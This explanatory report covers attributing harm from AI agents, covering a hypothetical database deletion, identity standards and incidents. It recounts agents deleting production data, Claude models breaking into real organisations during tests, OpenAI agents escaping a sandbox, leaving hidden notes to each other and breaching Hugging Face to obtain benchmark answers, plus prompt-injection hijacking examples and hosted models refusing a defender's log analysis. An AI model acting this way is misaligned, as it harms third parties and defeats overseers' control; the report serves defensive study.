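# Acting before attribution is settled when an AI agent may have caused harm

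## Who or what could have caused the harm, and who has to act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. Companies give such agents mailboxes, database accounts and payment rights, and some agents start further agents to handle parts of a job. When an action taken through one of these accounts causes damage, the people affected want to know who or what was behind it. Linking a harmful action to its source is called attribution. It often takes much longer than the damage did, so people have to decide what to do while attribution is unresolved, meaning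 that two or more explanations remain credible and call for different responses.

In a hypothetical case, a property-management company keeps its tenant records in a database that another firm hosts. Dana, an employee, has set up an agent to merge duplicate records, and the company has given the agent its own database account. At 2:14 one morning, that account deletes 40,000 records. The host's log shows a valid key and well-formed commands. Dana says her only instruction to the agent was to merge duplicates.

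Dana is the operator, the person who sets up and instructs the agent. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use and answers for it. The model provider is the firm that hosts the language model the agent calls and keeps records of those calls. Four explanations fit what the host can see:

1. The agent acted outside its instructions. It classed most of the table as duplicates, say, and deleted what it should have merged.
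2. The operator directed the act. Dana told the agent to delete the records and now denies it.
3. An outsider hijacked the agent, which means redirecting an agent that belongs to someone else. A letter that a tenant uploaded might contain hidden text instructing any AI system that reads it to empty the table.
4. Someone used a spoofed or stolen agent identity. They copied the account's key and typed the commands themselves, and the agent took no part. Spoofing means presenting a false identity, and it also covers an agent posing as a person or as another agent.

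Real agents have already gone beyond their instructions in small ways. An alert from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), describes an assistant that reserved gym classes outside the permitted booking period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives examples of the other three explanations. In one, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In another, instructions planted in phishing emails lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The guidance also warns that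 attackers can steal the secret keys agents use to identify themselves, particularly where an organisation never changes the keys or shares one among several agents.

A similar puzzle arose before AI agents. In the 2016 essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin imagines an office worker whose spreadsheet disappears. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it, but Susan denies doing it. She may be lying or have forgotten, someone may have tricked her, or someone may have posed as her. These possibilities roughly match direction, hijacking and spoofing. The example doesn't include software, such as an AI agent, that might have deleted the file without anyone wanting it gone. Lin does allow for accidents, but he says attribution usually becomes a concern only after investigators have decided there was foul play. They often presume this because the behaviour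 is so unlikely to have any other cause.

Agents weaken that presumption. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. A saboteur would have done much the same, but the OECD incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

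### When more than one explanation is true

The PocketOS incident also shows how causes combine. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) and misused a root token, a key with full rights over the hosting account. The database would probably have survived if the agent had been unable to reach a key with far more power than its task needed, or if it had not used that key.

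*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in aviation and treats every agent incident as a chain of causes. The earlier causes are how developers trained and built the system and the context the agent worked in, meaning its task, its tools and the content it read. These lead to the agent's own errors of understanding or execution, which are closest to the harm. On this view, even a hijacking has a cause within the organizations that built or ran the agent, because somebody there let untrusted text reach it without adequate filtering.

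Who gets blamed depends partly on which link in the causal chain people name. In December 2025 a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud division went down in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had chosen to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. Amazon answered that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, and The Decoder quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". The two accounts could both be true, since a misconfigured role would explain why the deletion was possible but not why the agent would pick deletion, if it did. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a reason to prefer the explanation that blamed an engineer's settings.

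A company can also change its mind about its own agents. On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). By September, it had found a fourth incident and re-run parts of the transcripts, edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and said it should not have drawn such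 strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still held that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, so the open connection and the models' behaviour were both causes.

People's roles and actions can also make it hard to settle on one explanation. The insider in the firewall example is outside the privileged IT group, so they are neither quite the agent's operator nor an outsider. A hijacker can make an agent disclose its key and then use the key directly, so an incident that starts as a hijacking becomes a case of stolen identity. An investigator who has found one cause therefore has good reason to keep looking.

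### Four levels of attribution

"Who did it?" can mean several things. For ordinary intrusions, Lin distinguishes the machine, the human who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. For agents, it helps to distinguish four levels: the software instance, the account, the person, and the legally responsible party.

An instance is one running copy of an agent. Dana's company might run ten copies under a single database key, so the host's log would identify the key but not which copy used it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, four separate runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. Once people find the right instance, they know which process to stop. They may still not know whose account with a model provider pays for the model calls, because the database key and the provider account are different credentials and may belong to different people.

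If credentials were stolen, identifying the account does not establish who used it. Lin compares this to a car that kills a pedestrian, where knowing that John Doe owns the car does not establish that he was driving. It is also possible that the agent misread its task and no human chose the deletion, though a company may still be held responsible for it.

Moving from the person to the responsible party is a different kind of step, because facts alone do not settle it. In Lin's main scenario, a Chinese citizen named George, sitting in Greece, attacks an American military computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. One could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and choosing among them takes legal and political judgement. In the property company's case, the candidates would be Dana, her employer,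 the maker of the agent software and perhaps the database host.

The level of attribution needed depends on the intended action. Stopping further deletions only requires identifying the account. Disciplining Dana requires identifying the person, and claiming damages requires identifying a responsible party. People also don't always settle the levels in order. Lin describes how in 2013 the security firm Mandiant tied a long espionage campaign to a unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, but was far less sure of the real names of the individuals at the keyboards.

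### What each party can see

Different organisations hold the evidence that would connect these levels. The affected party is whoever suffers or observes the harm. In the invented case, this means both the property company, which owns the records, and the host, which observed the harm. An oversight body is a regulator, security agency, court or appointed investigator with power over the other organisations.

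| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | The harmful actions, and the accounts and network traffic they came through | The agent's instructions, the model provider, the account behind the model calls |
| Operator and deployer | The instructions, the tools and the agent's own action log | The provider's internal records, and what a thief did with a stolen key elsewhere |
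| Model provider | The text sent to the model, its output, the time, the session and the account | What the agent then did in the world, and any text the operator altered or removed before sending it |
| Oversight body | What the others report, or what it can compel them to hand over | Most of the incident while it is happening |

This division follows *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which argues that agents are no more anonymous than human attackers. But an affected party has no quick way to turn what it saw into a search that a provider could run across its many simultaneous sessions, so the paper proposes a tracing protocol to do this. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the source became clear only when the victim's investigation was linked to a separate one at OpenAI, whose agents were responsible.

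One organisation can hold several of the roles in the table. Anthropic, for example, was both operator and provider in its own incidents. An operator who runs a model on its own machines has no outside provider, so there are no separate provider records. The affected party may notice nothing. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The operator has the fullest view but also the most to hide if the act was deliberate.

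Even a complete view of one agent may not be enough when several are involved. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. The six agencies describe the same difficulty inside one company, where planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of a decision and leave fragmented logs.

### Why waiting is costly, and acting too

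If a thief holds the agent's key, they can keep using it while the investigation continues. The seven runs in the Anthropic incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to have stepped in. One run put a malicious software package on a public repository for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. At PocketOS, the harm took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, so the decisions were about how to handle the 30-hour outage that followed.

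Evidence may also be deleted before anyone looks for it. Providers keep their call records for a limited time, and internet companies may keep the records that link an address to a customer only briefly. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January 2026, and the company found it in August. The company could not have found the incident if it had kept transcripts for only six months.

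Another reason to act quickly is that other copies of the agent may be running. Chocron and colleagues note that one operator may run many agents at once and that a single task can start several more. Stopping only the copy someone noticed leaves the others running, possibly under the same mistaken or malicious instruction.

Acting early can also harm people. Suppose Dana's agent also passes tenants' emergency repair requests to plumbers and electricians. Shutting it down at 2:20 in the morning stops that service too, and if the culprit is a thief with a copied key, the deletions will continue. Cancelling the key would stop both the thief and the agent, but if hidden text in a tenant's letter caused the deletion, the letter will still be there when the agent restarts with a new key.

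A hasty shutdown can also destroy the evidence that would tell these cases apart. The agent's recent inputs and working notes, possibly including the hidden instruction, may exist only in the memory of the running process. Investigators may not be able to recreate the episode by running the agent again. The six agencies warn that agents can act differently even when the prompts appear identical.

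Another risk is accusing the wrong party. In Lin's scenario, George had taken over the computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, without her knowledge, and the attack traffic came from her machine. If an outsider hijacks a deployer's agent, the deployer is in a similar position to Karen. A provider that closes the deployer's account as abusive punishes a victim, and the hijacker can move on to another agent.

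How sure people must be before containing an agent therefore depends on how much harm that restriction would do if it were a mistake. Suspending the database key for an hour while the host copies its logs would delay some merging of records, but a tenant could be left without heating if the whole agent were suspended on a freezing night.

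## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: response without a known attacker

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, responded to an intruder it could not identify. The intruder was a group of AI agents run by OpenAI, which was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and broke in to get them. OpenAI had not intended this, and neither company connected the break-in with the test until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had removed the intruder.

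The companies' own reports are the safest source for the dates, because other accounts differ. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's August technical report gives 17 July. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in a Reuters story about the delay but did not specify them.

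Some of the differences come from counting different things. In Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the recovered activity runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. That includes the time the agents spent setting up a base on an outside computer. They were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half days, from 11 July. The two companies' records also differ. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents ran a command with full administrative rights on the outside computer at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI gives 11:34 for the first confirmed access of that kind.

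### Hugging Face's investigation

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday. The company was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and several related alerts together revealed the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

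According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, staff closed the weaknesses the intruder had used to enter, removed its remaining access and rebuilt the affected machines. They also replaced the affected credentials so that the old ones stopped working. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' role only well after the FBI had been notified (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026).

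None of these steps depended on knowing who the intruder was, since closing an entry point keeps out humans and AI agents alike. But not knowing probably made the response broader. Hugging Face couldn't tell what the intruder wanted, so it began replacing secrets that it had no reason to think were stolen, and it advised users in general to replace their access tokens. The only customer content it eventually found the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark.

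By 16 July, Hugging Face had described the attacker as an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research, that had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. It did not know which language model was behind the agents. It mentioned two possibilities: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an unrestricted open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run. The main model was instead an unreleased prototype that its own developer was running with safeguards deliberately reduced. Anyone who had assigned probabilities only to Hugging Face's two possibilities would have given the true explanation no weight.

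The attacker's owner was still publicly unknown on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the disclosure.

### The hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to review a log of more than 17,000 actions. Some of it came from the agents' own logs. Hugging Face had retrieved part of these, while stopping the intrusion, from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. Reviewing the entries by hand would have taken days, so the staff used language models.

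Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through the providers' online services. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, where the analysis took hours.

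The providers also had an attribution problem. Hugging Face pointed out that their filters could not distinguish an attacker's request full of attack commands from a similar request by a victim trying to understand an attack. Blocking both is a reasonable default if the provider knows nothing about the customer, but in this case the safeguards restricted the defender while the attacker's model ran without them. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, but it announced this on 21 July, eight days after the break-in had ended. Defenders would need this kind of approval before an incident for it to be much use during one.

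Hugging Face advised having a capable model tested and ready to run locally. The second reason it gave was that using a local model kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. That matters more when the attacker is unknown. Hugging Face thought a hosted model might be driving the attack, so any provider it sent the logs to could have been the one whose model was responsible.

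### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI had its first chance to stop the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The agents' test environment had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internal OpenAI server running JFrog's Artifactory. In May, agents working on other tasks had begun leaving notes for each other on this server. By the 26th, some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team had seen instances of both the note-passing and the forbidden internet access.

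On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for open network connections, inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The staff seem to have made that decision because they misjudged how serious the behaviour was. Lack of attribution doesn't explain it, since OpenAI knew internally which evaluation was responsible and had the authority to stop it. Pausing an internal test for a day would also have done little harm if the alert had proved trivial.

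The activity continued for another week, until its volume made the server unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then put a rebuilt server into service and blocked the routes that the agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July. The cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

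The repair addressed the server, but the agents found another way through it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board on 27 June. It attributes part of the problem to agent behaviour that doesn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security teams naturally look for the vulnerability in the server, so it might have taken a team that studies model behaviour to ask why the agents kept looking for vulnerabilities. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour must be escalated and who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate systems and notify outsiders.

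OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The disclosure contained no addresses, account names or other technical traces that another company could have checked against its logs. If the two companies had exchanged such traces that day, they might have made the connection three days earlier. But OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect itself, and Hugging Face had none to treat it differently from other customers.

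The next alert at OpenAI came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after a monitoring tool detected unusual calls to an identity service (a system that checks who may access what) linked to Artifactory. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of them ran on a different unreleased model. Agents running on that model had found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the roughly five and a half hours since the alert, agents had read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, and one of them had solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the stop began.

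### How the two investigations met

The connection came out of a routine courtesy. OpenAI describes the steps:

1. Investigators found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on a public storage service, which the report calls Organization 1. The file led them to an account there that the agents had been using to store data and tools. The account belonged to somebody else, whose credentials had leaked onto the internet.
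2. Among the files preserved from that account, they found credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July they contacted the company so that it could rotate them.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to its own break-in.
4. Hugging Face added that the same storage account had appeared in its investigation, and so had the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

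The evidence varied in strength. Stolen credentials circulate, so unrelated attackers can hold the same ones, and OpenAI took the overlap to show only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The shared storage account made coincidence much less likely. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but an outsider could have compromised OpenAI too and sent the attack through its server. OpenAI hadn't seen the break-in, but its records tied the storage account to its ExploitGym runs, which Hugging Face couldn't see. Those records made an outside attacker unlikely.

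Most of what is known about this exchange comes from OpenAI. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but the more independent inquiry by METR and Redwood Research (2026) covered only events up to 13 July. The August report is less flattering to OpenAI than its first public statement. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later report shows that the alert concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in while investigating that attack.

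The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raises the question of whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not found a model that would analyse its logs. OpenAI would probably have called Hugging Face anyway, because its alert and its discovery of the credentials did not depend on that analysis. But somebody at Hugging Face had to be able to recognise the credentials, the account and the hostname, which required the company to have done its own forensic work first.

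### Stopping the source

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who the attacker was, but it couldn't switch the agents off. Six days after it had shut them out, agents at OpenAI were still running and still breaking into things. Nor could it find every copy of what they had taken, or withdraw the model. Only OpenAI could do those things, and it had begun stopping the evaluation on 19 July because of the attack on its own systems. The wider measures came over the following ten days:

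- **20 July.** In the early hours, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories (storage areas) that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all. It initially denied outbound network access to every workload in the research environment where the agents had been running, and cut that environment off from Artifactory.
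- **23 July.** Staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved, and had locked away the weights, the files that make up the trained models.
- **25 July.** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.
- **29 July.** Staff found one more version from the same family still in light use, and shut it down.

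The last entry shows that a source can be hard to stop completely, even for the company that owns it. OpenAI fully controlled its own machines and knew which models it was looking for, but missed a running copy for six days after the reported shutdown. An outsider who had asked for the shutdown would have had no way to check that it was complete.

Knowing the source also made it possible to warn others. On 28 July OpenAI reported that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. It was notifying the services' owners. Hugging Face could perhaps have warned the owners of accounts that appeared in its logs, but it had no way to learn about the rest.

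Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police as a crime by an unknown attacker. The source turned out to be OpenAI, a company it worked with. On 21 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Reporting the break-in early had committed Hugging Face to very little, because it had not had to name a suspect and so had no accusation to retract.

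### Third parties wrongly linked to the attack

People outside the two companies did come under suspicion, because the agents had used an outside computer as a base. Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July. An early version, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described the base as a public environment for running code "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". The provider was Modal, a cloud computing company, and a reader could easily have concluded that the agents had broken into Modal itself.

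Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* denies this. A customer had built and published an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents' code ran inside that customer's container, a sealed-off part of the system, and affected no other customers. OpenAI's August report agrees.

The next question was who the customer was. On 29 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the agents had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, "the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark". CyberGym is an older benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, researchers who helped create ExploitGym. Anyone can set up a copy of CyberGym, and many people have, so the report did not establish that the researchers themselves had left open the system the agents used for their attack. One of them, Jingxuan He, said in a Bloomberg interview,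 carried in The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), that he did not know who had set up this copy.

Hugging Face corrected its timeline on 30 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the new wording, which describes the application as "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider" and clarifies that the ExploitGym team and its infrastructure had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation. Dubach adds that an unknown third party had deployed the application and labelled it CyberGym, and that the application had an open connection point that the original CyberGym software does not provide. In the same edit, Hugging Face softened its claim that the five datasets contained challenge solutions, saying only that their names and files suggested a connection with the benchmarks.

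The mistake was to treat the name on a piece of software as evidence of who was running it. The name showed which project the software came from, but the Modal account belonged to someone else. Modal would be best placed to identify the account's owner, but it declined to discuss the CyberGym connection with Axios. Nobody appears to have cut off any of the Berkeley group's access in the days before the correction.

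## Agent identifiers and what they prove

The CyberGym mix-up happened because every copy of a project's software carries the project's name. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent or its requests that shows which agent it is and, sometimes, who is responsible for it. Some identifiers are as easy to copy as a project's name. Others use cryptography to make copying hard, but even these prove only something fairly narrow.

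### What an identifier can point to

An identifier can point to a model, a running instance, an account or a legal person.

| It points to | What people can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Look up its test results and known faults | Which of its many copies acted |
| A running instance | Stop the right process and find its log | Who set it up, and what it had read |
| An account | Suspend access and find the customer | Whether the customer, an agent or a thief used it |
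| A legal person | Send a notice or a claim | Whether that person wanted the act |

The keys and tokens that agents commonly carry identify accounts, and each usually works with only one service. If the same agent misbehaves on a hotel site and an airline site, the two companies see unrelated tokens and can't tell that they are dealing with the same agent.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed giving agents their own identifiers, alongside monitoring and activity logs, as ways to find out who uses agents and for what. They suggested adding an "agent card" with details of the underlying system, the particular agent, and the people and companies involved.

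Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, then worked out a version for single instances, which they compare to an aircraft's tail number. The identifier names both the system and the instance, which is roughly one chat session. If an agent starts others, their IDs link back to the original. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and it starts more agents through several companies. The phone company stores each agent's ID with its calls, and the police follow the links back to the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the IDs might only save time, since the police could trace internet addresses instead, and that a scammer could choose a company that doesn't issue IDs.

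*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's ID from two things it might carry. One is a link to a legal person, like the registry behind a car's number plate, and the other is a certificate, a checked claim about the agent's behaviour or properties. An agent can therefore have a valid ID while its owner's name stays in a registry that few people can access.

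Tying an identifier to a model is also difficult because outsiders can't easily see which model is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose including a fingerprint of the model and a record of its usual behaviour in the identifier, so that a secretly substituted model would not match. They point out that SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying programs in data centres, verifies the machine or container but not the model inside it.

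### The standards under development

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, are working on signed web requests under the name Web Bot Auth. Meunier (2025) announced two early drafts in May. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 version, still a working document. The scheme would let a website recognise an agent without a prior arrangement.

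The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is concentrating on agents inside companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent could prove its authority for an action and how to tie that action to a person's approval. Their planned project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, though these are the harder case after an incident because the victim and the deployer may be strangers.

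The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of them. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI.) Neither effort has produced a finished standard for agents.

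### One signed request, step by step

Suppose that Dana's agent had sent its commands to the database host as signed web requests, with the property company running the signing software. Under Web Bot Auth, the process would go like this:

1. The company publishes a key. It creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it lists in a file at a fixed address on its website. No authority has to approve this. Anyone who fetches the file over an encrypted connection learns that whoever controls the address has listed that key. They don't learn that the owner is honest, or even that it is the company they have in mind, since a fraudster can publish a key under a similar name.
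2. The agent's software signs the request. It uses the private key to compute a signature over selected parts of the message, including the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the key file. The signature also carries a creation time and an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours apart. The sender can choose to leave out the specific page and the type of command, and the signature covers the body of the message only if the sender adds a digest of it (a short code computed from the content). If it covers only the site's name, someone who intercepts a signed request to merge two records could reuse the signature on a request to delete them.
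3. The host checks the signature. It fetches the key file, or uses a saved copy, and tests the signature against the listed key. A pass proves that someone holding a key published at the company's address signed the covered parts. The host has to look up the address and the key as a pair. If it searches by key alone, it could credit a request to whatever address the sender claimed, and the owner of that address would have no way to notice.
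4. The host looks up the responsible party. The address leads to a domain name and perhaps to a "Signature Agent Card", a file proposed by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, in which an agent's operator describes its identity and purpose. The card might tell the host whom to contact at 2:20 in the morning. But it is a self-description, and the signature doesn't make it true. Web Bot Auth doesn't authenticate human users either, so the host would need the company's own records to get as far as Dana.

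A valid signature would make it less likely that the deletion came from an outsider who knew the agent's name but didn't have its key, provided the signature covered the deletion command itself. It wouldn't help choose among the other explanations, because the software signs whatever the agent sends, whether the agent misread its task, Dana ordered the deletion, or hidden text in a tenant's letter caused it.

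### Credentials that record permission

Web Bot Auth doesn't address whether the agent had permission. Developers usually handle that with delegation credentials, such as tokens issued under the OAuth standard. Dana would log in to the host and approve the agent's access, and the host would issue a token limiting what the agent may do on her behalf. She wouldn't have to give the agent her password.

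NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, describes several refinements. Rich Authorization Requests allow narrower permissions, such as permission only to merge records in one table. When one agent hands work to another, Transaction Tokens would narrow the permission and pass it on.

The host could have refused the deletion if the token had allowed only merging. Even with a broader token, the host's records might show who had approved deletions, but they wouldn't show what Dana told the agent afterwards. Her approval also wouldn't prove that she had thought about it. NIST warns that when agents keep asking for permission, people become conditioned to click "allow" by reflex.

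Permission is also harder to trace when a request passes through an intermediary. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent using a remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. The website can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

### Copied names

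Websites have long recognised automated visitors partly by the user-agent string, a line of text in which the visitor names its own software, but anyone can put any name there.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from Cequence, a bot-protection company. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visitors were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is called credential stuffing. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week. A marketplace that believed the name would have blamed the wrong company, and blocking everything under that name would have shut out real customers' agents.

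DataDome, another bot-protection company, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name Meta-externalagent and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User, IT Brief New Zealand reports. The problem looks smaller as a share of traffic, since even PerplexityBot, the most impersonated by rate of the agents DataDome tracked, had nearly 2.4% false requests under its name.

The two companies' findings are compatible because an agent's name can be accurate in almost all ordinary traffic even if every request using it on a page under attack comes from an impersonator. Investigators are looking at the traffic that did the damage, so a low overall rate of impersonation should reassure them very little.

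### Stolen keys

If a thief signs a request with a stolen key, the host's signature check gives the same valid result as it would for the real agent. *IDs for AI Systems* uses the term "instance spoofing" for this kind of attack, in which someone attaches a genuine ID to their own agent.

Signing keys are harder to steal than API keys, the fixed passwords that programs send with each request. NIST notes that people often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds one can use it. A private signing key, by contrast, can stay on the signer's machine. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protects tokens in a similar way, because a thief who copies a token also needs a separate key to use it.

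An intruder who controls the machine may be able to get both, and the intruder can be another agent, as it was at OpenAI in July.

Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that a key has been stolen. The owner can remove the key from the published file, but other sites will keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies, which could take a day with the setting in Meunier and Major's example. Signatures made between the theft and the last refresh are therefore weak evidence against the owner. Earlier signatures keep their value as evidence if investigators can establish when the theft happened.

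### Credentials shared by many agents

If all the copies of Dana's agent share one signing key, a signature can't tell them apart any better than the shared database key could. Meunier and Major recommend that a company that wants to tell its agents apart give each one its own key, published in its own file. They also forbid signatures based on a secret shared by the agent and the website. Either side could have produced such a signature, so neither could prove to a court that the other did.

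A similar problem affects agent services with many customers. If a company signs every customer's requests with one key, the signature identifies the company, and only its internal records can identify the customer.

People also share credentials with their agents. NIST describes this as a common way to give an agent access to data and services, and many agents on office computers run under the user's account. The log then contains the employee's name whether she or the agent gave the command. This is a problem for an employer trying to discipline someone, and a worse one for an employee who did nothing and has to show it.

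Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies have more than 80 machine identities, including agents, service accounts and tokens, for every human one. They add that agents pass credentials along chains in which cryptographic checks are rare. Giving each agent its own short-lived credential would help, but at this scale a company would have to automate issuing them.

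### Agents that pose as people

Agents can also pass as human visitors. Pogorelec describes a new stream of traffic that reached a large telecom company's sites in September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser, signed in, passed multi-factor authentication (a second check beyond the password), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

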